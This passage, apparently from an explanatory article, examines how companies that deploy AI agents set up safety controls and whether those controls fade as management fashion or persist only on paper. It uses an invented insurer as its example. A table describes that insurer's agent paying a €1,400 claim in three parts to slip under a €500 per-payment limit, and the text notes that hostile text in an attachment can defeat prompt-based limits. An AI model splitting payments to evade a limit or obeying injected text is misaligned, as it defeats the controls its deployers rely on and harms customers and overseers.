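# Management fashion and AI safety controls in companies that use AI

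## AI safety controls in companies that use AI

An AI safety control is any rule, role, check or technical limit meant to prevent, detect or contain harm from an AI system. Public debate about such controls tends to centre on the laboratories that train large models, but most companies that use AI buy it rather than build it. They often buy a chatbot or an agent, a system that plans and acts over several steps, for example by updating a database or making a payment. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study of what 2,972 companies disclose about AI, argues that many of the most immediate operational, legal and social effects come from how companies across the wider economy deploy and manage these systems. Companies usually call their whole set of AI policies, roles, reviews and tools a responsible AI programme.

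Companies that use AI learn how to run safety control programmes largely from consultants, standards bodies and one another. Quality programmes and environmental standards spread similarly, and research on them suggests several futures for AI controls. Companies may drop the controls when interest fades, keep them as written policy without applying them, carry them out to no effect, or use them to govern their work. Judging which outcome is most likely requires knowing fairly precisely what each control should do and who can apply it.

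### Deployers and developers

A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer uses one in its own work. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction but uses the word "provider" for the developer. *Article 3*, as reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use.

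The roles of provider and deployer apply to a particular system, so one company can hold both. A bank that commissions an agent and puts it into service under its own name may be that agent's provider, even if it has never trained a model. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* describes the Act's rules for when a deployer that modifies a system becomes its provider.

A company that buys a proprietary model has no control over the training data and cannot inspect or change the model's parameters. The vendor may update the model on its own schedule, so the system the company tested in March may behave differently in June. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that those responsible for one part of an AI system's life often lack "full visibility or control over other parts".

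The deployer still controls much of what an agent can do and how freely it acts. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, calls these the agent's action-space and autonomy. The action-space depends on which tools the agent can reach and its permissions on them. Autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose how to pursue a goal, depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. If an agent can read a customer database but not write to it, a bad plan from the model cannot corrupt the records, though the agent might still leak them. The deployer has less control over computer-use agents, which operate an ordinary computer and browser. IMDA notes that such an agent can take any action a person could take there, without predefined tools.

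Some responsibilities are not clearly the vendor's or the deployer's. A vendor may hold part of the logs, and a fault may lie in the model, the deployer's data or the way the two interact. IMDA therefore advises companies to agree in advance which duties are theirs and which are the vendor's. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by an adviser who prepares companies for the Act, begins its list of common errors with deployers who regard controls as the vendor's job. The article draws on one practitioner's experience and does not measure how often this happens, but the error is understandable because the deployer may know little about the vendor's model.

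### The controls in order of use

An inventory comes first, because a company cannot control a system that it does not know it has. Staff sign up for tools on their own, and suppliers add AI features to software that a company bought years ago. The inventory aims to prevent systems from running without an owner. NIST includes one among its basic governance items. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of new guidance for US bank examiners, describes a fuller version, in which the inventory links each system's permitted uses to its owner, origin, autonomy, monitoring and fallback arrangements. ("Super intelligence" is the regulator's current term for what others call AI.)

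Before launch, someone has to assess the risk, both to keep AI out of jobs where its likely errors would do more harm than the company or its customers can bear and to decide how strict the later controls should be. IMDA asks what the agent can do, whether anyone can reverse its actions and how autonomous it is. The sophistication of the technology is a poor guide to risk. OCC (2026), the framework that Morrison Foerster summarises, comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. NIST wants the assessment to end in a decision on whether to go ahead, and lists non-AI alternatives among the things to consider. A material change to the system calls for a new assessment,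 which matters a great deal when the vendor controls the updates.

Limits on access and spending cap the damage from the mistakes an agent will sometimes make. A company can confine an agent to a sandbox (a sealed test environment), admit it to internal systems only, or let it reach outside services. It can also give the agent permission to read but not to write, and set a maximum payment. IMDA distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from controls in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. A €500 limit built into the payment system applies whatever the model produces, but a prompt telling the model not to pay more than €500 works only as long as the model follows it, and a misreading or hostile text hidden in a customer's attachment can defeat it.

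Human review is meant to catch wrong or irreversible decisions before they take effect. IMDA describes four levels of review, from most to least human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the person and the agent work together, and the person approves significant steps. At the third, the agent asks for approval only at critical points, such as before deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the fourth, people only observe and perhaps audit afterwards. Morrison Foerster explains that bank examiners use two broader categories. A human "in the loop" approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human "on the loop" watches and can step in.

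Review depends more than any other control on the people who perform it. IMDA acknowledges that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Even reviewers who have time may approve an agent's work without checking it properly because of automation bias, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a release from the country's digital ministry, defines as the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. This tendency grows stronger as agents improve. IMDA proposes monitoring the reviewers too, by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond.

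Logging and monitoring deal with errors that no single decision reveals. A log records what the agent did and, ideally, why. In monitoring, a person or another program examines those records and responds. Together they are meant to keep small errors from accumulating unnoticed and to preserve evidence for investigations. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC wants monitoring to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

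Incident response means deciding who acts after something goes wrong, who is told and how the company remedies the damage. It aims to keep a failure from spreading or recurring. For a deployer, it always involves an outside party, because the cause may lie in a model that the deployer cannot examine. The division of responsibility between them is unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters for future work.

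The last control is the ability to stop the system, which limits how long a harm can continue. NIST calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for using them. The company also needs another way to do the work. If it has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand, a manager will hesitate, perhaps with good reason, to switch the system off.

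### The main templates

Few companies devise their own list of controls. The best-known American template is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the agency released in January 2023 for voluntary use and is now revising. Its four functions are "govern" (policies, roles and the inventory of AI systems), "map" (a system's context and risks), "measure" (testing and monitoring) and "manage" (the response to risks, including deactivation). NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and that users may choose the parts that suit them. The vendor Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the framework has no certification or enforcement mechanism.

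ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the processes through which an organisation directs its use of AI. It covers assessing and treating risks, assessing a system's impact, and resources such as data, tools and staff. It overlaps enough with the American framework that NIST has matched its own items to the clauses of the standard's final draft. ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but a company can be certified to it, and RockCyber's *AI Governance Playbook*, a consultant's guide, presents it as the standard that auditors will ask about.

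The EU AI Act is legally binding on deployers within its scope. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, including those for certain uses in employment, education and law enforcement. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately. The article does not provide for a certificate for deployers, and its duties do not apply until December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

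Few companies publicly commit to any of these templates. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 13% of the companies in their study say they align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53% of that group name the EU AI Act. The figures are based on explicit statements in public documents and survey answers, so a company that follows NIST's framework without saying so would not be counted.

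### An invented insurer

An insurer might buy an AI agent to settle small claims, such as those for broken phones and lost luggage. The agent would read the claim and the photographs, compare them with the policy, and either pay or propose a denial. This example is plausible, given that Singapore's financial regulator issued AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

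The insurer has five controls. An inventory entry lists the agent's owner, its vendor, the model version and the actions the agent can take. A payment limit stops the agent from paying more than €500 per claim. A claims handler must review every denial before the customer receives it. A log stores the documents, the agent's reasons, the amount and the handler's decision. A stop switch lets the duty manager halt the agent and send all claims to a manual queue.

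Suppose the agent proposes 100 denials a day and ten of them are wrong. In the first version, a backlog builds up and a supervisor sets the software to confirm denials automatically, although the written policy still requires a human review. All ten wrong denials go out. In the second version, the handlers open every case, but they have twenty seconds for each and see only the agent's own summary, and they confirm all 100. The log contains 100 human reviews, but ten customers still lose money that the insurer owes them. In the third version, the handlers see the original photographs and the insurance policy, have time to read them, and may overrule the agent without asking anyone. They catch eight of the ten errors and tell the agent's owner what went wrong.

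The other four controls can go the same three ways.

| Control | Not carried out | Carried out without effect | Carried out and works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Nobody registers the agent | Staff update the entry every quarter, but nobody consults it | The vendor reports a fault in one model version, and the owner finds and retests the agent that day |
| Payment limit | The policy states €500, but nobody configures the payment system | The system blocks single payments above €500, and the agent pays a €1,400 claim in three parts | The system caps the total for each claim and passes larger ones to a handler |
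| Log | An engineer turns logging off to save storage | The log is complete, and nobody reads it | A weekly check reveals a jump in denials for one phone model, and the team corrects the cause |
| Stop switch | Nobody connects the switch to the live system | Staff test the switch, but it halts new claims only, and faulty payments already in the queue go out | The manager halts the agent and its queue within minutes, and staff settle claims by hand |

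Researchers on organisations call it policy–practice decoupling when a company adopts a policy but does not carry it out, and means–ends decoupling when the company carries out the policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose.

A control is substantive if the company carries it out and it lowers the chance or size of harm, like the review that catches eight errors in ten. A symbolic control makes the company look careful but does not change what the AI system or its users do. The automatic confirmation and the twenty-second review are both symbolic, even if nobody at the insurer meant to deceive anyone and the handlers in the second version are working as hard as they can.

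Some controls fit neither definition. If the insurer reacted to the review rule by having the agent keep asking customers for more documents instead of proposing denials, the rule would have changed the agent's conduct but left customers no better off. The rule would then be a case of means–ends decoupling, but not merely symbolic. The word "lowers" also implies a comparison with the same agent without the control. An insurer may have very few wrong denials because it bought a good model, and its review may add nothing.

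## The case that safety controls are a passing fashion

A company can also give up a control, even one that works. Managers turn to a newer programme, the people who ran the old one change jobs, and nobody asks for the budget again. The best-known account of why this happens to management techniques is *Management Fashion* (1996), by Eric Abrahamson, an organisational researcher at Columbia University. It describes a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief that a technique leads rational management progress. Consultancies, management gurus, business publications and business schools act as fashion setters by spreading such beliefs.

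### How a fashion starts and why it ends

The theory begins with two expectations that managers face. Under the norm of rationality, investors, customers and employees expect managers to use the most efficient means to important ends. In much of management, nobody can say with confidence what those means are, so managers protect themselves from losing support by using, or appearing to use, techniques that the people around them already believe are efficient. Under the norm of progress, the same people expect managers to replace their techniques with new and better ones over time.

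The two norms create steady demand for techniques that look both efficient and new, and fashion setters compete to supply them. Most techniques probably start with a manager who has a practical problem. Fashion setters pick a few of these techniques, guessing what managers will want next. They work out an argument for each one and spread it through articles, books and courses.

Promoters of a technique have to persuade managers that they have a performance gap, meaning that their company achieves less than it should, and that the technique closes this gap better than older methods do. The evidence for these claims varies a great deal. Abrahamson notes that a solid body of research by business-school scholars backed the fashion for job enrichment. For other techniques, promoters pointed to a few successful companies and urged everyone else to copy them.

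A technique cannot count as the latest progress for long. If managers still held up the same one after twenty years, they would seem to have made no progress in the meantime. Managers of well-regarded companies also take up a technique partly for the status of standing apart from other companies, so they need a new one once the others have copied it. A consultancy that sticks with an old technique starts to look behind the times.

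Abrahamson does not count every rise and fall in a technique's popularity as a fashion. If a regulator requires a technique and later withdraws the requirement, its popularity will rise and fall without fashion setters causing the change. The same can happen when the problem a technique addresses goes away. If an insurer built a review process to comply with the EU AI Act and dismantled it after legislators repealed the relevant article, it would be responding to the law, so its decision would be little evidence of a fashion.

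### The rise and fall of quality circles

Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve their product. In the early 1980s, American managers were worried about Japanese competitors, and promoters of the circles pointed out that Japanese companies used them.

Quality circles spread very fast. In a New York Stock Exchange survey that Abrahamson cites, nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting them between 1980 and 1982. Lawler and Mohrman put adoption at 90% among the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. A later survey by Castorina and Wood found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 adopters had abandoned their circles by 1987. Together, these figures imply that about 450 of the 500 companies adopted circles and fewer than 90 still had them in 1987.

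That calculation is rough because it combines one team's estimate with another team's survey. The figures also don't include how many workers took part. A company with one circle in one factory could count as an adopter, and it would lose very little by dropping that circle. Still, the overall pattern is hard to explain if companies adopted circles because they had good evidence that circles worked.

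Press coverage changed at about the same time. The yearly number of articles on quality circles grew quickly, began to fall after 1983 and was back at its earlier level by 1986. Similar counts would be easy to produce for AI governance, but they may not reflect what companies do. Abrahamson and Michigan, in *The interrelation between supply and demand in the market for management fashions*, warn that researchers have hardly tested whether the promotion and the use of techniques rise and fall together. The few studies that looked at both have conflicting results.

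The tone of the articles also changed. Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management Fashion*, studied what promoters and critics of quality circles wrote over the whole cycle. The writing was emotional and enthusiastic and gave few reasons during the upswing, then became calmer and more qualified during the downswing. They call this superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they are learning what works but are wrong about how actions and results are linked. Unfortunately for companies, the careful writing appears after most of them have already decided.

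### Joining at an expected loss

Enthusiasm alone does not explain why sceptical managers join. Abrahamson and Lori Rosenkopf, a management researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, published a mathematical model of this in 1993. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, restate its basic rule:

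*B* = *I* + *A* × *n*

Here *I* is a firm's private estimate of what it would gain from a technique, which is negative if it expects a loss. *A* is ambiguity, or how much managers lack clear facts about the technique's results. *n* is the number or share of firms that had adopted it by the end of the previous round. The firm adopts the technique if *B*, its overall assessment, is above zero.

The product *A* × *n* is the bandwagon pressure. Managers may worry that their company will look abnormal to its stakeholders if it lacks a common practice. They may also fear falling behind if the technique succeeds, or suspect that the adopters know something they do not. These worries are stronger when the facts are unclear, so the model multiplies the share of adopters by ambiguity.

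Suppose ten firms have private estimates running from 0.05 down to −0.85 in steps of 0.10, and ambiguity is 1. Only the first firm expects a gain, and the average estimate is a loss of 0.40. The first firm adopts on its own judgement, which brings the share of adopters to 0.1. The second firm expects to lose 0.05, but the pressure is now 0.1, so its assessment rises to 0.05 and it adopts. The share is then 0.2, which is enough for the third firm, whose estimate is −0.15, to adopt. One more firm adopts in each round until the tenth, which expects to lose 0.85 but faces a pressure of 0.9. All ten firms end up adopting, although nine privately expect a loss.

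With ambiguity at 0.4, the first firm still adopts, but it creates a pressure of only 0.04. The second firm's assessment is −0.01, so it stays out, and so does everyone after it. The levels in between show how abruptly the outcome can change:

| Ambiguity | Firms that adopt | Adopters that expect a loss | Sum of the adopters' own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 |
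| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | −0.75 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 9 | −4.00 |

A rise in ambiguity from 0.4 to 0.8 adds two firms. A further rise of 0.15 adds seven.

The basic rule covers only adoption, but it can be extended by assuming that a firm keeps a technique for as long as its assessment stays above zero. Suppose all ten firms have adopted, and ambiguity then falls with experience from 1 to 0.4. The pressure falls to 0.4, and the five most sceptical firms leave. Their departure halves the pressure, so two more leave, and then another, until only two remain. This result resembles the quality-circle figures only because of the numbers chosen here, but the mechanism may be real. Abrahamson and Fairchild found calmer articles in the downswing, as one would expect if the facts were becoming clearer.

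Rosenkopf and Abrahamson added two refinements and simulated them with 20 organisations that expected, on average, to lose by adopting. In the first, adopters with better reputations exert more pressure on others to adopt. Techniques spread furthest when the most reputable organisations adopted first, but reputation made little difference at low ambiguity because organisations mostly followed their own estimates. In the second, organisations learn after a delay what earlier adopters earned. Bandwagons still formed, even though most of the reported results were poor. When ambiguity is high, managers give such results little weight, and many may have adopted before they hear the results.

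The bandwagon model explains a fashion's rise better than its fall. *Coevolution in management fashion* (Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, 2014) uses a computer simulation to produce whole cycles without assuming gullible managers or unusually persuasive consultants. Firms and consultants have limited information and copy whichever of their peers perform best. Techniques kept rising and falling in popularity when a firm's results depended heavily on its choice of consultant. A popular technique attracted weak consultants, whose poor work damaged its reputation. Good consultants left for less crowded techniques, and the cycle began again. The paper also identifies conditions that weakened the cycles, including some related to how clients and consultants are matched. A simulation can show that imitation is enough to produce fashions, but not that it produced any particular one.

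### What adopters gained

Joining a bandwagon may be sensible for the people who decide to do it. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, looked for the benefits among 100 of the largest American industrial companies. They counted press articles that linked each company with quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment, and adjusted the counts for company size. To separate publicity from practice, they also used another team's interviews with managers. That team had identified 36 of the 100 companies as serious users of total quality management, a company-wide approach to improving quality.

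Staw and Epstein found no improvement in financial returns over periods of up to five years. But executives and financial analysts admired the companies more than others of similar size and performance, and rated them more innovative and better managed. Serious users of total quality management scored about 0.35 points higher on *Fortune* magazine's reputation survey in 1995 than comparable companies that had started from the same reputation in 1991. This is a fair difference, since the standard deviation of the scores was 0.88. Their chief executives also received higher salaries and bonuses, though no more long-term pay, which usually depends on results.

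Staw and Epstein found that a company's press coverage and its actual use of a technique each predicted a better reputation, even after controlling for the other. A company could therefore gain some of the reputational benefit by becoming known for a technique, however little its staff used it.

The finding on reputation carries over to AI controls more easily than the finding on profit. A safety control is supposed to prevent harm, much of which may fall on customers and never appear in the company's accounts. Staw and Epstein suggest that they might have found benefits in individual factories, or in more direct measures such as product defects. Their study suggests that a board might reward a chief executive for a responsible AI programme without finding out whether it prevents harm, but gives no reason to think that AI controls fail to prevent harm.

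### What this predicts for AI controls

If AI safety controls are a fashion, we would expect them to spread quickly once fashion setters agree on them. We would also expect companies to use them superficially, because much of the approval comes from appearing to have them, and to replace them after some years with something that has a newer name. Abrahamson states the first and last predictions fairly directly. The prediction of superficial use is an inference from his emphasis on appearances and from the rewards for publicity that Staw and Epstein measured.

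AI safety controls seem prone to bandwagons because their results are hard to see. A control works by preventing harm, so a company that has had no incidents cannot easily tell whether it has a good control, a good AI model or good luck. In the bandwagon model, managers attend most to what other companies are doing when ambiguity is high, as it is here.

Some controls have more ambiguous effects than others, however. The invented insurer's payment system can list every payment above €500 that it blocked, so a manager can see what the limit does. A responsible AI committee or a statement of principles produces no comparable record. The fashion theory therefore fits the visible parts of a programme, such as committees and principles, better than it fits the technical limits. The insurer might well dissolve its committee in 2030 but keep the payment limit, if only because someone would be blamed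 if another €1,400 payment went through.

A change of name is weak evidence of a change in controls. The American bank regulator already writes "super intelligence" where most others write "AI", and it still asks for an inventory and for monitoring in its framework. To show that companies dropped a control because it went out of fashion, one would have to find companies that still use agents for the same work, under the same legal duties, but no longer review or limit what the agents do.

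So far the evidence for rapid spread is mixed. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study, 13% of companies say they align with a formal framework, far below the 90% adoption that Lawler and Mohrman estimated for quality circles. The two samples are very different, and the 13% could reflect either the early stage of rapid adoption or a slower spread. The rise and fall in articles on quality circles is also not a reliable guide to timing. Abrahamson and Piazza (2020) argue in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age* that social media and constant internet access have radically changed how managers find and discuss new practices.

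### Real needs also drive demand

Abrahamson offers one reply to the fashion argument. He holds that management fashions, unlike hemlines, don't depend on taste alone. Managers also adopt techniques because technical and economic changes have opened real performance gaps that they want to learn how to close. American manufacturers in 1980, for example, did face better Japanese products. Similarly, a company that gives an agent access to its payment system has a new problem, regardless of what consultants say about it.

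This weakens the case that companies will lose interest in AI controls altogether. As long as agents can pay the wrong person or delete the wrong records, managers will have some reason to look for a remedy. How strongly they feel that need depends on who bears the harm. A mistaken payment appears in the insurer's own accounts, but a customer who accepts a wrong denial may never complain. Abrahamson makes the related point that gaps are more likely to shape demand if fashion setters bring them to managers' attention.

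But a lasting need does not protect any particular technique. Companies still needed to make good products in 1987, when most of the large adopters had dropped their quality circles. Abrahamson treats the circles as a forerunner of the total quality programmes that followed, so interest in quality continued while the favoured method changed. Something similar could happen to AI controls, and it might do little harm. If the next programme has a new name but keeps the insurer's payment limit and its review of denials, customers are no worse off. The danger is that a new team takes over without knowing why the limit covers the total for each claim and not just single payments, and sets it up wrongly.

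Safety controls may also swing like a pendulum. Abrahamson describes organisations that centralise until local units have too little freedom, decentralise until head office loses control, and then reverse again. Strict approval of an agent's actions slows the work that the company bought the agent to speed up. Managers might loosen approvals after a quiet year and tighten them after an expensive mistake. Controls would then come and go because of a real conflict between speed and safety, and fashion setters would supply a suitable argument each time.

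### Fashions that lasted

Some management fashions never go away. Late in the nineteenth century, American companies experimented with company churches, company towns and employee vacations. The churches and towns soon went out of fashion, but vacations became so ordinary that few people now think of them as a management technique. The example appears in *Clashing Fashions and Institutions* (Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues, 2015), which tried to measure when techniques disappear by tracking 579 labels for them in a large database of business articles from 1971 to 2012.

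They reasoned that a label's risk of disappearing should grow with its age if only fashion were at work, and shrink if only habit were, because people come to take an old technique for granted. They found that the risk rose until a label was about 18 years old and then fell. They explain this by saying that the push for novelty acts quickly while habit builds slowly, so a technique that gets through its middle years has a good chance of staying.

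Eighteen years is a long time in this context, but the measure is generous because it counts a label as alive from the year of the first article about it to the year of the last. By this measure, business process reengineering, a popular 1990s method for redesigning how work flows through a company, lasted 21 years, though hardly anyone would call it a thriving technique in 2012. The study tracks words in articles and cannot show what companies did. But it implies that a few more years of lively discussion about responsible AI would be weak evidence that the programmes will last.

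In *How are management fashions institutionalized?*, Perkmann and Spicer (2008) reviewed 26 empirical works on how management practices spread. They concluded that a fashion is more likely to last when people do several kinds of work to support it. Political work wins the backing of powerful organisations and puts the practice into rules. Technical work turns a loose idea into procedures, standards and training. Cultural work ties the practice to values and identities, often by creating a profession that depends on it.

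Total quality management had all of these. Its supporters lobbied governments and standards bodies, specialists wrote formal standards, and companies came to employ quality managers who had their own associations. It had a lasting effect on how companies handle quality, even after people talked about it less. "Excellence" and reengineering both faded. "Excellence", which a bestselling management book made famous in 1982, had eloquent promoters but no rigorous standards or professional group behind it. Reengineering had technical models, but little effort went into building a profession around it.

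One study that Perkmann and Spicer reviewed compared small-group activities, which include quality circles, in Sweden, Japan and the United States. Trade unions supported the groups in Sweden, and powerful employers' organisations did so in Japan. The American Productivity Center tried to play a similar role but could not win over the industrial members of its own board. Weak backing may therefore explain the collapse of quality circles in the United States as much as the technique itself does.

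Consultants' advice may also improve after a boom ends. Perkmann and Spicer describe research by David and Strang on the market for advice about total quality management. Generalist firms with little technical knowledge dominated that market during the boom. As the fashion declined, specialists made up a growing share of it, and clients had become more knowledgeable. A company that buys help with AI controls at the height of interest may therefore get worse advice than one that buys it five years later.

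On this account, AI controls have better prospects than quality circles had in the United States. The EU AI Act already imposes legal duties, and ISO/IEC 42001 provides a formal standard. It is less clear whether AI governance will become a settled profession, with people whose careers depend on keeping the controls in place. No single sponsor has to organise these supports. In the cases Perkmann and Spicer reviewed, many organisations contributed separately, and the effects added up over time.

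Perkmann and Spicer judged the techniques after the outcome was known, so their conclusion needs some caution. Standards and professions may help a practice survive, but they may also form around a practice that is already surviving for other reasons. Perkmann and Spicer present their conclusions as propositions for others to test.

A safety control's survival is also weak evidence that it works. Perkmann and Spicer note that a standard can exist whether or not companies apply it as uniformly as its promoters claim. The hypothetical insurer could keep its certificate for a decade while its claims handlers continue to approve denials after twenty seconds of review.

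## The case that companies adopt policies without changing the work

A company that loses interest in a safety control can leave the written rule in place, because keeping it takes almost no effort and abolishing it might attract attention. Abrahamson's theory of fashion predicts that companies will replace their techniques after some years. Other research, in the sociology of organisations, predicts that the policy will stay in place while people work much as they did before. Ceremonial adoption means taking up a practice for the approval it brings, whether or not it works.

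### Two demands that conflict

The classic explanation comes from Meyer and Rowan, two Stanford sociologists who had studied schools, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They started from the observation that organisations often break their own rules and fail to carry out decisions, yet keep adding rules and departments. This would be odd if formal structures existed only to coordinate the work.

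Meyer and Rowan answer that formal structures also bring legitimacy, the general belief that an organisation is run properly and deserves support. Most people expect a responsible organisation to have certain parts, such as a personnel office or a safety department. They call such expectations myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether the parts work in a particular case, not that the expectations are false. An organisation without the expected parts looks negligent to courts, insurers and its own staff. For example, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them.

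But the organisation also has to do its work at a reasonable cost, and the approved structures can get in the way. Because they are general, they may not fit a particular case, as when a government curriculum doesn't suit the children in a given classroom. They also come from different sources and may contradict one another. The invented insurer would have both problems. Its customers expect a person to review every denial, but the board bought the agent to settle claims quickly with fewer staff. Its auditors want complete logs, while its privacy officer wants to delete customers' photographs as soon as possible.

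Meyer and Rowan consider several solutions and find a flaw in each. The insurer could refuse to review denials and defend itself as efficient, but it would lose approval and might struggle to prove its efficiency. It could apply the rule rigidly and let claims pile up until customers lost patience. It could admit that the policy doesn't fit the work, but then the policy would no longer earn it approval. Or it could promise reform, which would concede that the present arrangement is inadequate.

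The more stable solution is to keep the policy but let the work proceed independently of it, which is called policy–practice decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and do not inspect it closely. They describe goals in terms that nobody can measure. For example, Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Managers also avoid collecting data on results.

This also explains why organisations avoid inspection. The insurer could easily count how often its claims handlers overrule the agent, but if they had overruled none of 3,000 denials, someone would have to explain why. A manager who never asks for the count can go on sincerely believing that the reviews take place. Meyer and Rowan call this the logic of confidence, in which people assume that everyone else is doing their job properly. Outsiders such as boards, accrediting agencies and government departments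 often go along with it, accepting credentials at face value because this is more stable and certain than inspection.

Companies can adopt policies without changing the work, and without committing fraud. In Meyer and Rowan's account, staff who believe in the organisation improvise behind the scenes to keep the work going, often breaking the formal rules.

Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test and did not expect every organisation to adopt policies without changing the work. They expected wide gaps between policy and practice where outsiders find the results hard to judge, as in schools, and closer control where customers can easily evaluate the product. An insurer can spot overpayments more easily than its customers can spot wrong denials, so the theory implies that the insurer is more likely to enforce its payment limit than its review of denials.

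### Three pressures to adopt the same policy

Meyer and Rowan say less about how a whole industry comes to have the same structures. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argue that organisations grow more alike through three processes, which they call coercive, mimetic and normative.

Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organisations a company depends on. The EU AI Act, for example, imposes duties on deployers of high-risk systems. A large customer can also apply coercive pressure by refusing to sign a contract until its supplier produces an AI policy.

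Mimetic pressure is pressure to copy others when nobody is sure what works. An insurer that doesn't know how to supervise an agent might set up a responsible AI committee because a respected competitor has one. This resembles Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's bandwagon, in which other companies' choices have the most influence when ambiguity is high.

Normative pressure comes from professions. People who take the same courses and belong to the same associations bring the same ideas of good practice to each employer. A new AI governance manager at an insurer might introduce the inventory template and risk questionnaire she used in her last two jobs, without anyone asking whether they suit an insurer.

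These pressures explain why companies adopt similar policies, but not whether they follow them. Meyer and Rowan expect organisations in an industry to look alike on paper and differ a good deal in practice. If fifty insurers publish nearly identical rules on human review, the similarity is not evidence that the rules work, or even that the insurers' claims handlers all do the same thing.

### Buybacks that companies announced but did not make

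Decoupling is hard to test for because researchers can usually see the policy but not the practice. Share buybacks are an exception, because a company's board approves a plan to buy back a stated number of its own shares and later records show how many it bought. The plan doesn't oblige the company to buy any.

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) tracks stock buyback plans at 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. Investors were pressing managers to show that they served shareholders, and a buyback returns cash that managers might otherwise spend on expansion or perks. The companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years.

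Westphal and Zajac measured how far a company carried out its buyback plan by dividing the shares it bought in a year by the number still available under the plan. The average score was 0.09, which is what a company would get if it could buy ten million shares and bought 900,000. Because the score covers only one year, purchases over several years could add up to much more. On earlier plans, the companies had left an average of 57% of the shares unbought.

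Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by combining the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors', the share of directors who joined later, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They argue that powerful executives wanted the approval that came with a buyback plan but also wanted to keep control of the cash.

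Decoupling also spread through personal contacts. Companies bought back less stock if they shared a director with companies that had not carried out their own buyback plans. They also bought back less if they were linked to companies that had adopted executive incentive plans without using them, or if they had done this themselves. Executives seem to have learned from one kind of policy that they could adopt another without carrying it out. If the same is true of AI, a company's record on privacy or environmental policies may be a better guide to its AI controls than the text of its AI policy.

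The effects were fairly small, however. The results imply that a company with a chief executive of average power would buy about 2 percentage points less of its available shares each year if its direct board links were all to companies that had bought none of their planned shares, rather than all of them. The difference grows to about 3.5 points if the chief executive's power is one standard deviation above average. These differences are noticeable against an average of 9%, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Companies also have innocent reasons not to buy, such as a lawsuit or an unexpected research project. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are unlikely to coincide systematically with powerful chief executives, and they controlled for cash flow, debt, size and performance.

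The investors who had asked for accountability did not punish companies for this. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes a later study in which Zajac and Westphal examined 860 buyback plans that 463 companies announced between 1980 and 1994. Share prices tended to fall after these announcements before the mid-1980s and to rise after them from then on. Investors reacted more favourably over the same years in which companies carried out fewer of their plans.

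On the day of an announcement, nobody knows whether the company will keep its promise, so this doesn't show that investors ignored a broken one. But investors could have learned from experience that many companies did not keep such promises, and they apparently gave this little weight. David Ikenberry, a finance researcher, however, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that deceptive buyback programmes are the exception and that prices soon dip if earnings don't support the rise.

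Unused policies may also do harm by removing the pressure for better ones. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied executive incentive plans at more than 400 corporations over ten years. Investors reacted well to plans that companies never used, and companies with such plans were less likely to make other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. Similarly, a board that has just approved an AI policy on human review may feel it has dealt with the matter and turn down a request to pay for more claims handlers.

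The comparison with AI is imperfect because a buyback plan doesn't govern anyone's daily work. But investors had money at stake and could look up how many shares a company bought. An insurer's customers can't look up how its claims handlers review denials, so an insurer could probably leave its review policy unused with less risk of discovery.

### Whether late adopters only want approval

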